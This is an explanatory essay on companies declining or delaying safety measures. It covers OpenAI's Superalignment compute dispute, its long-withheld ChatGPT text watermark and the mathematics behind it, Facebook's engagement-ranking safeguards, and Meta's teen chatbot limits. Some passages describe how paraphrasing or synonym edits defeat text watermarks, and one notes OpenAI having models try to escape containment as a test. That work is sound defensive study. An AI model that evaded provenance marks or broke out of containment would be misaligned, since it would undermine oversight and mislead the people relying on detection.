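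An executive could also have doubted that alignment deserved so much computing power. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that prominent AI researchers including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun considered the fear of AI as a threat to humanity overhyped. But this argument would have been awkward for OpenAI, because it had said when it announced the team that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction.

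Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both. OpenAI's exit agreements allowed the company to take back the vested equity of former employees who criticised it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that he had not known about this provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing the paperwork. The sources' fear was a good reason for anonymity, but without names outsiders cannot judge how much of the budget decisions each source saw.

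Leike supported part of their account under his own name. On 17 May 2024, he explained his resignation in a series of posts, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" in the previous few months. This is milder than the claim that leadership routinely refused the team's requests, and Leike gave no percentage. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that he had also disagreed with leadership about the company's core priorities "for quite some time".

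Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023. That month Sutskever and other board members fired Altman, the staff rebelled and Altman returned. Sutskever lost his board seat and never came back to work, although he did not formally leave until May 2024. These sources thought he had been the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source objected that the team had been short of compute from the beginning. Both accounts could be true, but if the shortage began while Sutskever still had his influence, his loss of it can't fully explain the shortage.

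### What the trial added

Sutskever's departure is weaker evidence about compute than Leike's. In his farewell post, which Fortune (2024) reproduced, he was confident that OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence "that is both safe and beneficial". His former teacher Geoffrey Hinton told Bloomberg that Sutskever had wanted significant resources for safety and that Altman had not, but Hinton was outside the company. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever gave a different reason for leaving, "a big new vision", according to Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*. The vision led to his new company, Safe Superintelligence.

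He gave the deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a for-profit company, and testified again at the trial in 2026. Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026) recounts his testimony that he had spent about a year collecting evidence of what he saw as Altman's dishonesty. He also called Superalignment's work the most important at OpenAI "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. This shows how highly he valued the team, but not how much compute it received.

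Murati would have been a better witness on that point, if Kahn's sources were right about her role. But *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) describes her testimony about a different dispute. She said that Altman had falsely told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board.

Courthouse News reported that Rosie Campbell, another witness, said OpenAI "became a product focused organization" over time. OpenAI's lawyer pointed out that she had not been an executive or a board member. That limits what she could know about decisions executives and the board made, but it doesn't refute her general impression.

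The trial apparently produced no figure for the team's compute, perhaps because the judge kept the case away from the dangers of AI. When Musk's lawyer said that AI could kill everyone, the judge barred such statements in front of the jury (Delouya, Gold and Maruf, 2026, *Elon Musk’s courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week*). The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but it was not asked to decide whether OpenAI had kept its promise to Superalignment.

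### One team or many

When Leike left, OpenAI reassigned the team's remaining staff, about 25 people, to other parts of the company. It said it was integrating their work more deeply into its research teams and had begun weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Altman conceded that Leike was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". He and Greg Brockman, the company's president, then published a longer reply saying OpenAI was willing to delay releases over safety concerns. Neither Axios nor Kahn reports that Altman or Brockman answered the complaint about compute.

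Altman and Brockman wanted rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this to mean much more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theoretical ways of making future models safe. That emphasis is reasonable, because researchers learn a lot from the faults of real models. But Superalignment wasn't especially theoretical. Its founders had planned to study many of the problems empirically on existing models, and its December 2023 paper reported experiments.

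Google and Meta have also spread safety and responsibility staff across their organisations. All three companies argued that the work should happen throughout the company rather than in a separate team. The interview studies partly support this argument, since many ethics workers heard about a product only when it was too late to redesign it. A researcher who works beside the people training a model can find a fault while it is still easy to fix.

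Critics of these reorganisations told Axios that a dedicated team is the best way to get safety work the resources it needs and a say in decisions. Superalignment weakens their argument, because it was a dedicated team and still didn't get the compute it was promised. But it had named leaders and a promised share, so Leike and Kahn's sources could complain about a specific shortfall. Once the researchers are spread over several teams, their compute becomes part of other projects' budgets. Outsiders would then struggle to work out how much goes to long-term alignment, and even managers inside the company may not know.

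### After Superalignment

By August 2024, about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence at OpenAI remained, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company. John Schulman, a co-founder, was among those who had left. Kokotajlo told Goldman that people were "sort of individually giving up", though he said he couldn't speak to everyone's reasons for leaving. He had resigned in April, so his count probably relied on what friends told him, and he was a critic of the company.

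Kokotajlo also said that some of the remaining Superalignment researchers had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. But he described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks, and said the communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what was appropriate to publish. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

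Similar reorganisations followed. OpenAI reportedly ended its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, but that team explained the company's mission to staff and the public, so its end is weak evidence about technical research. The disputed reorganisation of the Preparedness team is more relevant. OpenAI told Constantin that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. This arrangement could combine the advantages of both models, with specialists close to the work and one executive responsible for all of it. How well it works depends largely on whether Jain can also obtain compute for them.

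OpenAI continued alignment research after Superalignment ended. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its containment so that staff can find the weaknesses. Some of this resembles the 2023 plan, which also used AI systems to test other AI systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the work will also involve outside groups, including Goodfire, which will analyse models during training, and Transluce, which will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.

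This partly supports OpenAI's argument, because alignment tests that a model must pass during training can affect it more directly than a separate team's papers. However, the new measures came only after the Hugging Face attack, more than two years after OpenAI had integrated the alignment researchers into other teams. California has since sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges that the company's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The allegation is unproven but close to what Leike wrote in 2024.

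OpenAI also has not solved the research problem it gave its Superalignment team in 2023. The company writes that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" and so depends heavily on isolating models during training. The team's four-year deadline would have been July 2027.

OpenAI's leadership has shown it can find a lot of compute for safety when the danger is immediate. A month after the Hugging Face attack, Constantin (2026) reported the overhead of the new monitoring in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. That compute protects against models OpenAI already has, whereas the Superalignment team asked for compute to prepare for models that did not yet exist.

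## The ChatGPT text watermark that OpenAI did not release

For years, OpenAI's leadership held back a text watermark, a safety measure that hides a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words so that the developer can recognise the text later. The company's Superalignment team lost an argument over compute, but the watermark needed hardly any.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, developed the watermark in 2022 while on leave at OpenAI. In a November 2022 talk, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, he argued that most harmful uses of a text model depend on hiding the model's involvement. His examples included students who submit a model's essays as their own and propagandists who flood blogs with generated comments.

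Hendrik Kirchner, an OpenAI engineer, built a working prototype of the watermark, and Aaronson hoped the company would include it in future models. In November 2026, OpenAI switched on a different watermark, only in the European Union.

### Choosing words with a secret key

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and the company's server draws one at random according to these probabilities. Aaronson's method changes only how the token is drawn. It uses a pseudorandom function, whose results look random to anyone without its secret key. The function combines the key with the last few tokens and gives each candidate token $i$ a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1. The system then picks the token with the largest $r_i^{1/p_i}$, where $p_i$ is the model's probability for token $i$. Aaronson explained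 this rule in an interview with Filan (2023).

Suppose the model is choosing between two words with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the key gives them the numbers 0.5 and 0.7. The first word scores $0.5^{1/0.6}$, about 0.31, and the second scores $0.7^{1/0.4}$, about 0.41. The system picks the second word, even though the model gave it a lower probability. The key's numbers change with the preceding words, and over many such choices the system would still pick the first word 60% of the time.

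To see why, take any value $x$ between 0 and 1. The score of word $i$ is below $x$ when $r_i$ is below $x^{p_i}$, which happens with probability $x^{p_i}$. The probabilities of all the other words add up to $1-p_i$, so the chance that all their scores are below $x$ is $x^{1-p_i}$. The chance that word $i$ wins is therefore

$$\int_0^1 p_i x^{p_i-1} \cdot x^{1-p_i}\,dx = \int_0^1 p_i\,dx = p_i.$$

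Course slides from UC San Diego call a scheme with this property "distortion-free". The property holds on average over the random-looking numbers. With one fixed key, the same preceding words always lead to the same choice, so a user who repeats a prompt may get the same answer. Later designs try to avoid this.

The detector needs the text and the key, but not the prompt or the model's probabilities. It recalculates $r$ for each word in the text and adds up $-\ln(1-r)$. The word chosen in the example adds $-\ln(0.3)$, or about 1.20. In text without the watermark, $r$ is unrelated to which word appears, and the average per word is 1. Watermarked text contains more words with a high $r$, and for the two words in the example the average rises to about 1.49.

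A single word is very weak evidence, because 30% of unmarked words also add 1.20 or more. Longer texts give stronger evidence. Suppose one word in four involves a choice like the one above, and the model has no real choice about the rest. In a text of 200 words, the watermark raises the expected total from 200 to about 224, while chance typically moves the total by about 14. In 800 words, the watermark adds about 98, and chance typically moves the total by about 28. Aaronson said the prototype needed a few hundred tokens for a reasonable signal.

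OpenAI could instead have stored everything its models wrote and searched that database for a given text. Aaronson thought this might be necessary in some criminal cases, but a search could reveal how other people had been using the model. A match would also be weak evidence of the source when many writers would produce the same text, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers.

### Two surveys and a long argument

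The Wall Street Journal made the dispute public in an August 2024 report by Deepa Seetharaman and Matt Barnum, based on internal documents and people familiar with the matter. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes the report's opening, which says OpenAI had debated the project for roughly two years and had been able to release it for about one. One of the sources said that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button."

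An April 2023 survey commissioned by OpenAI found that people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one, according to a Journal passage quoted in Willison (2024). OpenAI also surveyed ChatGPT users that month, and nearly a third said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark. The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* describes OpenAI as torn between acting responsibly and protecting its revenue.

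The two results are compatible, since the public benefits from detection and some users want to hide their use of ChatGPT. It is hard to estimate from the second result how much usage OpenAI would lose. If all users started at the same level and a third of them each wrote 10% less with ChatGPT, total use would fall by about 3%. If that third stopped using it, total use would fall by a third. People also find it easier to say in a survey that they would use a product less than to do so.

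Two years after the Journal's story, Aaronson wrote in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* (2026) that "OpenAI leadership decided against deploying watermarking", mostly because customers might dislike it and switch to a competitor that didn't use watermarking. He did not name any executives. As the inventor, he has a stake in the matter, but his explanation fits the survey, and he worked at OpenAI while it was considering his method.

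If he is right, the alignment tax consisted almost entirely of lost customers. The method adds no words to the output and requires no change to the model. Anthropic, which now uses a related method, reports that its effect on speed is negligible.

OpenAI gave a different explanation in public. It confirmed the research to TechCrunch, whose report Ray's Curation (2024) reposted, and called the method "technically promising" but risky. The company said it was taking a "deliberate approach" because of the complexities and the likely effects beyond OpenAI. Its own post, *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), also discussed the risks. BTW Media's *OpenAI's text watermarking method for detecting AI-generated text* highlights two of these risks, neither related to losing customers: people could get around the watermark, and it might harm people who are not native English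 speakers.

### How well the objections hold up

The Journal reported that the watermark was 99.9% effective. The newsletter item *OpenAI's unreleased ChatGPT detector* adds that this requires ChatGPT to have written enough new text. The figure is plausible for long, unedited passages, but it doesn't show how well the watermark works on a short answer or an essay that a student has reworked. It also means little without the rate at which the detector wrongly flags human writing.

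OpenAI had already learned how much that rate matters from a classifier it released in 2023, which tried to recognise AI text by its style. According to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, the classifier caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, and OpenAI withdrew it after six months. In a class of 100 students where 20 hand in essays written by ChatGPT, the classifier would correctly flag about 5 essays and wrongly flag about 7, so most of the accused students would be innocent. A watermark detector that caught 80% of the ChatGPT essays and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would catch 16 and wrongly flag about one.

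A watermark could harm non-native speakers even when the detector is correct. Someone who writes a report in Polish and has ChatGPT translate it would hand in marked text, although the ideas and the work are hers. An employer or teacher who treated every watermark as proof of cheating would treat her unfairly. This objection is easy to confuse with a problem of style-based classifiers, which may mistake simple or formulaic English for a machine's. A watermark detector checks whether the words match a secret key, so a person's style should make little difference to the rate of false alarms. The risk to non-native speakers is a good reason to be careful about how people interpret a positive result, and perhaps about who can run the detector, but a weaker reason to have no watermark at all.

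The strongest technical objection to the watermark is that people can evade it. Aaronson raised this himself in his 2022 lecture, saying the signal would survive if someone added or deleted a few words, but not if another AI paraphrased the text. Theorists have since argued that, under certain assumptions, no watermark can be completely secure, though some readers of Aaronson's blog doubt that those assumptions hold in practice. A determined propagandist would therefore probably escape detection, but the watermark might still catch careless users, such as a student who pastes in an answer.

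Before a release could help anyone, OpenAI also had to decide who could use the detector. If it were public, a student who cheats could check whether an edited essay still triggers it, but if only OpenAI had access, teachers could not check essays.

### Google's test on Gemini

Google put a text watermark into its products even though OpenAI had not. Google DeepMind described the method, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* in October 2024. The system draws several candidate words according to the model's probabilities, then picks one through a tournament in which numbers derived from a secret key decide each round. Aaronson considers it very similar to his own proposal.

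Google DeepMind tested the method on real users in an experiment covering about 20 million responses from its chatbot Gemini, some with the watermark and some without. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) reports that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference between the two. In a separate controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side also saw no difference in quality.

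This is good evidence that a watermark doesn't have to make answers worse. It doesn't address the worry that Aaronson attributes to OpenAI's leadership, because users who rate an answer can't see the watermark in it, whereas the survey asked users how they would behave if they knew about it.

Google also reduced the risk of upsetting its customers by heavily restricting access to the text detector. Aaronson says this made Google's watermark less useful to fellow academics, who kept asking him how to check their students' work. Google showed that a large company could watermark its text, but by restricting the detector it took on less commercial risk than OpenAI was considering.

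When Anthropic announced a watermark for its model Claude in August 2026, some customers objected on principle. John Gruber, a prominent blogger about Apple, called it a perversion of writing. Aaronson replied that Gruber had misunderstood the mathematics, since the model's words were always chosen by a random draw. Aaronson is right about the mathematics, but an executive worried about customers also has to consider the objections of those who are mistaken.

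### What European law changed

In 2022 Aaronson imagined that watermarks might become an industry standard if they proved cheap and did not reduce quality. Four years later, Anthropic and OpenAI both named the European Union's AI Act as their reason for adopting a watermark. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the act has required companies that provide generative AI to mark text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read, using methods that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible".

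Services already on the market had until 2 December to comply, and the duty now covers every provider in the EU, according to Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Spelling corrections are exempt, according to Gameblog's *L'Europe impose mercredi deux règles aux IA comme ChatGPT et Claude* (2026). A separate rule requires publishers to visibly label AI-written text about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and a publisher takes responsibility for it.

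The law does not require a particular watermark or a minimum detection rate. A voluntary Code of Practice, which Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta have signed, offers companies one way to show they comply. The code exempts outputs shorter than 200 tokens, according to Desmarais in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules* (2026).

OpenAI announced its watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) still describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. The company switched textGrain on in November, according to a Le Monde report cited by Clubic's *L’UE impose un marquage pour les contenus générés par IA*. It applies to ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU, on free and paid plans. Elsewhere, it is off by default, but developers can turn it on for some of OpenAI's models.

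OpenAI ran its own tests to measure evasion, an old objection to the watermark. The results below are for a detector set to flag 1% of unmarked passages by mistake.

| Passage | Share of watermarked passages detected |
| --- | --- |
| 200 tokens, unedited | About 80% |
| 400 tokens, unedited | About 95% |
| 400 tokens in a separate editing test, before any changes | About 92% |
| The same, with 10% of words replaced by synonyms | 66% |
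| The same, with 25% of words replaced by synonyms | 17% |

ETV Bharat's *OpenAI To Add Invisible Watermarks To Text Generated By ChatGPT And Codex* (2026) gives 62% instead of 66% for the lighter edit. It also reports that detection was much worse for subjects such as mathematics, where the model has fewer words to choose from.

Small edits damage the watermark so much because the number for each word depends on the words before it. Suppose it depends on the previous four. If an editor changes 10% of words at random, the chance that a word and the four before it all stay unchanged is $0.9^5$, or about 59%. If the editor changes 25%, that chance falls to about 24%.

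Part of the weakness is specific to textGrain. To preserve more variety in the model's answers, its designers let developers limit how much of the model's randomness the key may replace. The detector still adds up scores of the form $-\ln(1-Y)$, where $Y$ is a number derived from the key. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) proves that this design weakens detection.

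Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee consider a text of $n$ words in which a fraction $n^{-p}$ of the words still carry the watermark after editing. The chance that the model picks a word other than its most likely one is about $n^{-q}$. As texts get longer, a detector can find Aaronson's watermark if $2p+q<1$, but it can find textGrain in its basic form only if $2p+2q<1$. With $q=0.4$, $p$ must be below 0.3 for Aaronson's method and below 0.1 for textGrain. In a 10,000-word text, roughly 6% of the words must still carry Aaronson's watermark, compared with 40% for textGrain. These figures ignore constant factors and can't be relied on for a single essay. The researchers also construct a simple scheme that preserves as much randomness as textGrain and remains detectable in a case where textGrain does not, so preserving variety doesn't by itself explain why textGrain is harder to detect.

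Nobody outside OpenAI has yet confirmed the company's results. Two researchers with access to the detector, one at Cornell University and one at a Slovak research institute, told Desmarais that they had only just received it and had not begun evaluating it. Only researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves can use the detector, so most teachers still cannot. Anthropic has promised a detection service for Claude.

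OpenAI's actions in 2026 cast some doubt on its earlier reasons for not releasing a watermark. It released one that it knew light editing could defeat, so this weakness was not decisive once the law required a watermark. The law also removed much of the commercial risk, because ChatGPT's main competitors in Europe have the same duty. This fits Aaronson's account, but a company that sincerely thought the technology too weak might also do only what the law demanded. OpenAI's decision to limit the watermark to Europe is consistent with either motive. Anthropic watermarks Claude's text worldwide, but says this is because it has no durable way to limit the watermark by region.

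OpenAI has been more willing to mark images than text. It reported in June 2026 that images made with ChatGPT carry signed metadata about their origin and an invisible SynthID watermark, and that it had given the public access to a tool for checking them. Marking images may carry less commercial risk because fewer people probably need to pass off an image as their own work than an essay or a business report.

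Aaronson had hoped that California would solve the problem of competition by requiring every company to mark its output, but he says the state's rules cover audiovisual content and exempt text. A student in Los Angeles can therefore still hand in a ChatGPT essay with no watermark, while a student in Paris who makes the same request should get a marked one.

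## Safeguards proposed and declined at Meta

OpenAI had only a survey to suggest how many users it might lose by adding a watermark. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, can measure such losses because it first tests changes on a small share of users. Internal documents show what safeguards its staff proposed in two disputes and, less directly, how Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, responded. Between 2018 and 2021, when the company was still called Facebook, they disagreed about how it ranked posts. From 2024, they disagreed about Meta's companion chatbots and what limits to place on their conversations with teenagers.

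### Points for a reaction

Each time a user refreshes Facebook's News Feed, software recalculates the order of the posts. It gives every post a single score, which can draw on more than 10,000 signals (Merrill and Oremus, *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, 2021). In January 2018 the head of News Feed announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) that the feed would start to favour posts likely to spark conversations and "meaningful interactions" between people. The company called the new measure meaningful social interactions, or MSI.

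Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Hagey and Horwitz (2021), describes a second motive found in internal memos. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook. The two motives are compatible, since people would probably leave an app that was bad for them, as an employee said in a training video.

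Staff had just over a month to choose the weights. They surveyed tens of thousands of users and searched company data, according to an internal note in a CNN Business report carried by KVIA. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that the measure came out of a lot of research and that the company had tested several versions. Hagey and Horwitz published the resulting weights.

| Interaction | Points |
| --- | --- |
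| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Facebook multiplied these points by further factors, depending on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group.

The points could favour anger, as in this invented example. Suppose Facebook can show 1,000 people either a holiday photo or an angry political post, and it correctly predicts how they would respond to each. The table leaves out the extra factors.

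| Response from 1,000 viewers | Holiday photo | Angry post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likes | 300 (300 points) | 20 (20 points) |
| Angry reactions | 0 | 40 (200 points) |
| Reshares without text | 0 | 30 (150 points) |
| Significant comments | 5 (150 points) | 6 (180 points) |
| Total | 305 responses, 450 points | 96 responses, 550 points |

The photo gets three times as many responses, but the angry post ranks higher.

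The real system also included a prediction called downstream MSI, which raised a post's score if people were likely to share or comment on it as it passed along a chain of reshares. Suppose the system predicts that the angry post will get ten additional significant comments from people further down the chain, and counts them in full. The angry post then scores 850, while the photo, which nobody reshares, stays at 450.

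### Signs of trouble

The change achieved much of what the business wanted. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. One internal memo also found that users considered posts from people close to them more meaningful. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

Publishers and politicians complained too. Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, wrote to a Facebook executive that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. A political party in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative because of the algorithm. Both had an interest in blaming Facebook, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in half a year and a party may prefer not to take responsibility for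 its own negative posts.

The company's data scientists are more reliable sources because they had the usage data and less reason to exaggerate. They wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". In 2019 they also found that angry reactions were much more frequent on posts containing political or health misinformation. These findings show which posts benefited from the new points, but don't prove that the points caused people to write such posts.

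### What integrity staff proposed

Facebook's integrity teams worked on the quality and trustworthiness of what people saw. In April 2019 one of their data scientists proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. The teams later focused on downstream MSI. In early tests, reducing its influence on civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content. Facebook adopted the change for those two categories in spring 2020.

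This safeguard depended on a classifier that had to recognise a post as civic or health-related. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal post, explains that the civic classifier missed many civic posts in many of the countries where the company feared violence. The post therefore proposes testing the removal of downstream MSI from all posts in such countries. The test would compare this with two other measures, one that slowed down posts moving quickly along a reshare chain and one that reduced the distribution of posts at least two reshares from the original.

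They planned to run the experiment for a month on 4% of users in most of the highest-risk countries, with 3% divided among the three measures and 1% as a control group. They would check the effects on misinformation, inflammatory posts, MSI and the number of visits. They thought measures like these were easier to defend than removing posts, since Facebook would not have to judge the content of individual posts.

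By July 2019, other staff had a proposal to make several emoji reactions worth no more than a like, or nothing. In the invented example, counting an angry reaction as a like lowers the post's direct score from 550 to 390, below the photo's 450. With the 300 downstream points, the post would still score 690 and rank first. Removing only downstream MSI would leave the post at 550, still ahead of the photo. The photo ranks first only if Facebook makes both changes.

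Facebook's scoring system sometimes made an existing safeguard ineffective. The company could halve the score of a post it considered harmful, which usually pushed the post well down the feed. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, while a few reached a billion, so halving those scores made no practical difference.

### Zuckerberg's condition

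Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, took several proposals to Zuckerberg. One was to extend the downstream change beyond civic and health posts, and beyond the few countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar, where Facebook was already making changes. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad," she wrote to colleagues in an April 2020 memo that Hagey and Horwitz obtained. She said he was open to testing the idea, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

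Stepanov wrote this shortly after the meeting for people who needed to act on it, so she had good reason to get the substance right. It is still her summary, and the published extracts don't show how large a loss would have been "material" or whether Zuckerberg had seen an estimate of the harm. He refused a general launch on the terms she describes, and left one possible if tests showed only a small loss.

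The condition was hard to meet because Facebook measured the loss in the same points that had caused the problem. If it showed those 1,000 people the holiday photo instead of the angry post, they would respond three times as often, but recorded MSI would fall from 550 to 450, or from 850 to 450 if the downstream comments count. Preventing an angry argument would therefore register as a loss in the test. James, the intern in the interview studies, described a similar burden of proof.

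Leadership had reasonable grounds for caution. The change would have affected every kind of post, including appeals for missing people and local news that spread through the same chains. Leadership had also accepted it where the staff had the best evidence and where errors seemed most dangerous. But the staff wanted to go further because the classifier missed many posts in the countries most at risk, and that reason applies regardless of how ordinary posts in the United States should be treated.

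Critics have read more into the memo. Brian Boland, a former Facebook vice president, told CBS News that Zuckerberg "chose to stick with the growth side of the business". Boland knew the company well, and the condition about MSI supports his interpretation. Lawyers for Frances Haugen, the former employee who leaked the documents, went further and told the US financial regulator that Zuckerberg had misled investors about the purpose of MSI, according to Gizmodo. The memo can't prove this, because it records a decision from 2020 and Zuckerberg made his announcement in 2018.

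In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, said the disadvantages of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits for sensitive subjects. The integrity staff had made a similar argument, though the announcement covered political content rather than the whole feed.

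### The angry reaction

Facebook cut every reaction from five points to four in 2018. According to Merrill and Oremus, someone stopped the worldwide extension of the 2019 emoji proposal at the last minute, but the documents do not show who. A staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution" had won, because the company did not want to treat some emotions as better than others. This was a real difficulty because, as employees had pointed out, anger is a basic human emotion and may be essential to protests against corrupt governments.

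Further research showed that users disliked receiving angry reactions to their own posts. In 2020 Facebook cut all reactions to 1.5 points, and that September it set the angry reaction to zero and made "love" and "sad" worth two. The company's data scientists found that people saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. Users were as active as before.

So this safeguard had almost no alignment tax, and Facebook could have discovered that sooner by testing it. Facebook had some reason to expect this result. Users clicked the angry reaction 429 million times a week and the like button 63 billion times, so even at five points each, angry clicks added only about 3% as many points as likes. Removing downstream MSI might have had a larger alignment tax, because it affected comments and reshares, which were worth far more points.

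### Facebook's answers

In an interview quoted by Fortune (2021), Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of global policy management, denied that the company had ever "prioritized engagement over safety". The company also argued that harmful posts drive away users and advertisers, according to CBS News' *Facebook's response to 60 Minutes' report*. This may well be true over several years, but it is less reassuring about a particular decision, since the condition Stepanov recorded concerned an immediate loss of MSI.

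Joel Kaplan, then head of global public policy, said in 2020 that executives had approved some of the changes meant to improve civic discussion. He said that when he had opposed proposals, he wanted to bring discipline and rigour to the process.

Facebook's fullest reply is a 2021 memo to staff, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, written as the leaked documents were becoming public. It points out that polarisation in the United States began decades before social media and has declined in some countries where many people use Facebook, so a change to one platform's ranking can't explain it. The memo also says that hate speech makes up about 0.05% of content on the platform and that more than 40,000 people work on safety and security.

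This is a good answer to the claim that Facebook is the main cause of political division, but the integrity staff had claimed only that the ranking gave extra reach to false and hostile posts. The memo partly concedes this by acknowledging that the 2018 change made people more likely to come across relatives and old classmates with extreme views. The low figure for hate speech is also little evidence about falsehoods and insults that don't meet the company's definition of it.

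### A responsible AI team with a narrower task

Facebook also had a responsible AI team, separate from the integrity staff. Karen Hao described its work in a March 2021 MIT Technology Review article, *How Facebook Got Addicted to Spreading Misinformation*, for which she interviewed the team's leader, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, and current and former employees. The team concentrated on bias, for instance by building tools that checked whether a model worked equally well for different groups of users. It never made misinformation or polarisation its main concern, although the company's ranking models could worsen both.

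Hao argues that leadership preferred this emphasis because work on bias did not threaten growth. She says it could also help the company deal with proposed regulation and with Republican complaints that Facebook discriminated against conservatives. She inferred this motive from interviews. A simpler explanation is that misinformation was already the integrity teams' job and bias deserves its own specialists. But this division of labour meant that the people who studied misinformation needed executives' permission to change the ranking, while the Responsible AI team worked on bias.

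### Companion chatbots and teenagers

In early 2024 Meta released AI chatbots designed for companionship. The best evidence of what safety staff thought of the chatbots comes from emails and messages that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, obtained for a lawsuit against Meta. They became public in January 2026, and Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes them in detail.

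Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote in January 2024 that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic AI characters who were under 18. Antigone Davis, the head of global safety, agreed that staff should push to block them because such characters sexualise minors. Others wanted parents to be able to turn off the chatbots.

| Question | What safety staff wanted | What the documents attribute to Zuckerberg | Form of the evidence |
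| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Could adults have romances with under-18 characters? | No | No | A message from an unnamed employee, February 2024 |
| Could minors have sexual conversations? | Some objected to building chatbots for sexual and romantic use | No "explicit" conversations, at least for younger teenagers | The same message |
| How restrictive should the rules be overall? | More restrictive than he wanted | "Less restrictive than proposed", with racier conversations for adults | A summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024 |
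| Should parents be able to turn the chatbots off? | Yes | No | Messages between two employees, March 2024 |

Parental controls are the clearest example of a safeguard that staff proposed and leaders declined. One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for them, but that the leaders of the generative AI group had resisted, citing a decision by "Mark". This is a second-hand account of what Zuckerberg decided, and Reuters notes that the filing cites no messages or memos that he wrote himself. The group's leaders could have invoked his name to end the argument. Still, the employee evidently believed that the decision was his, and staff did not get the controls they had asked for.

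The reported messages include no reason for the refusal and no estimate of the cost. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked whether Meta wanted to be known for that. If he was right about the demand, letting parents turn the companions off might have eliminated much of teenagers' use, but the messages don't show that anyone refused for that reason.

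The state's filing alleges that Zuckerberg led Meta to overrule its integrity staff and to leave children without reasonable protection from sexual exploitation by its chatbots. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". He said that even the selected documents showed Zuckerberg ordering that younger users not get explicit chatbots and that adults not create romantic characters under 18.

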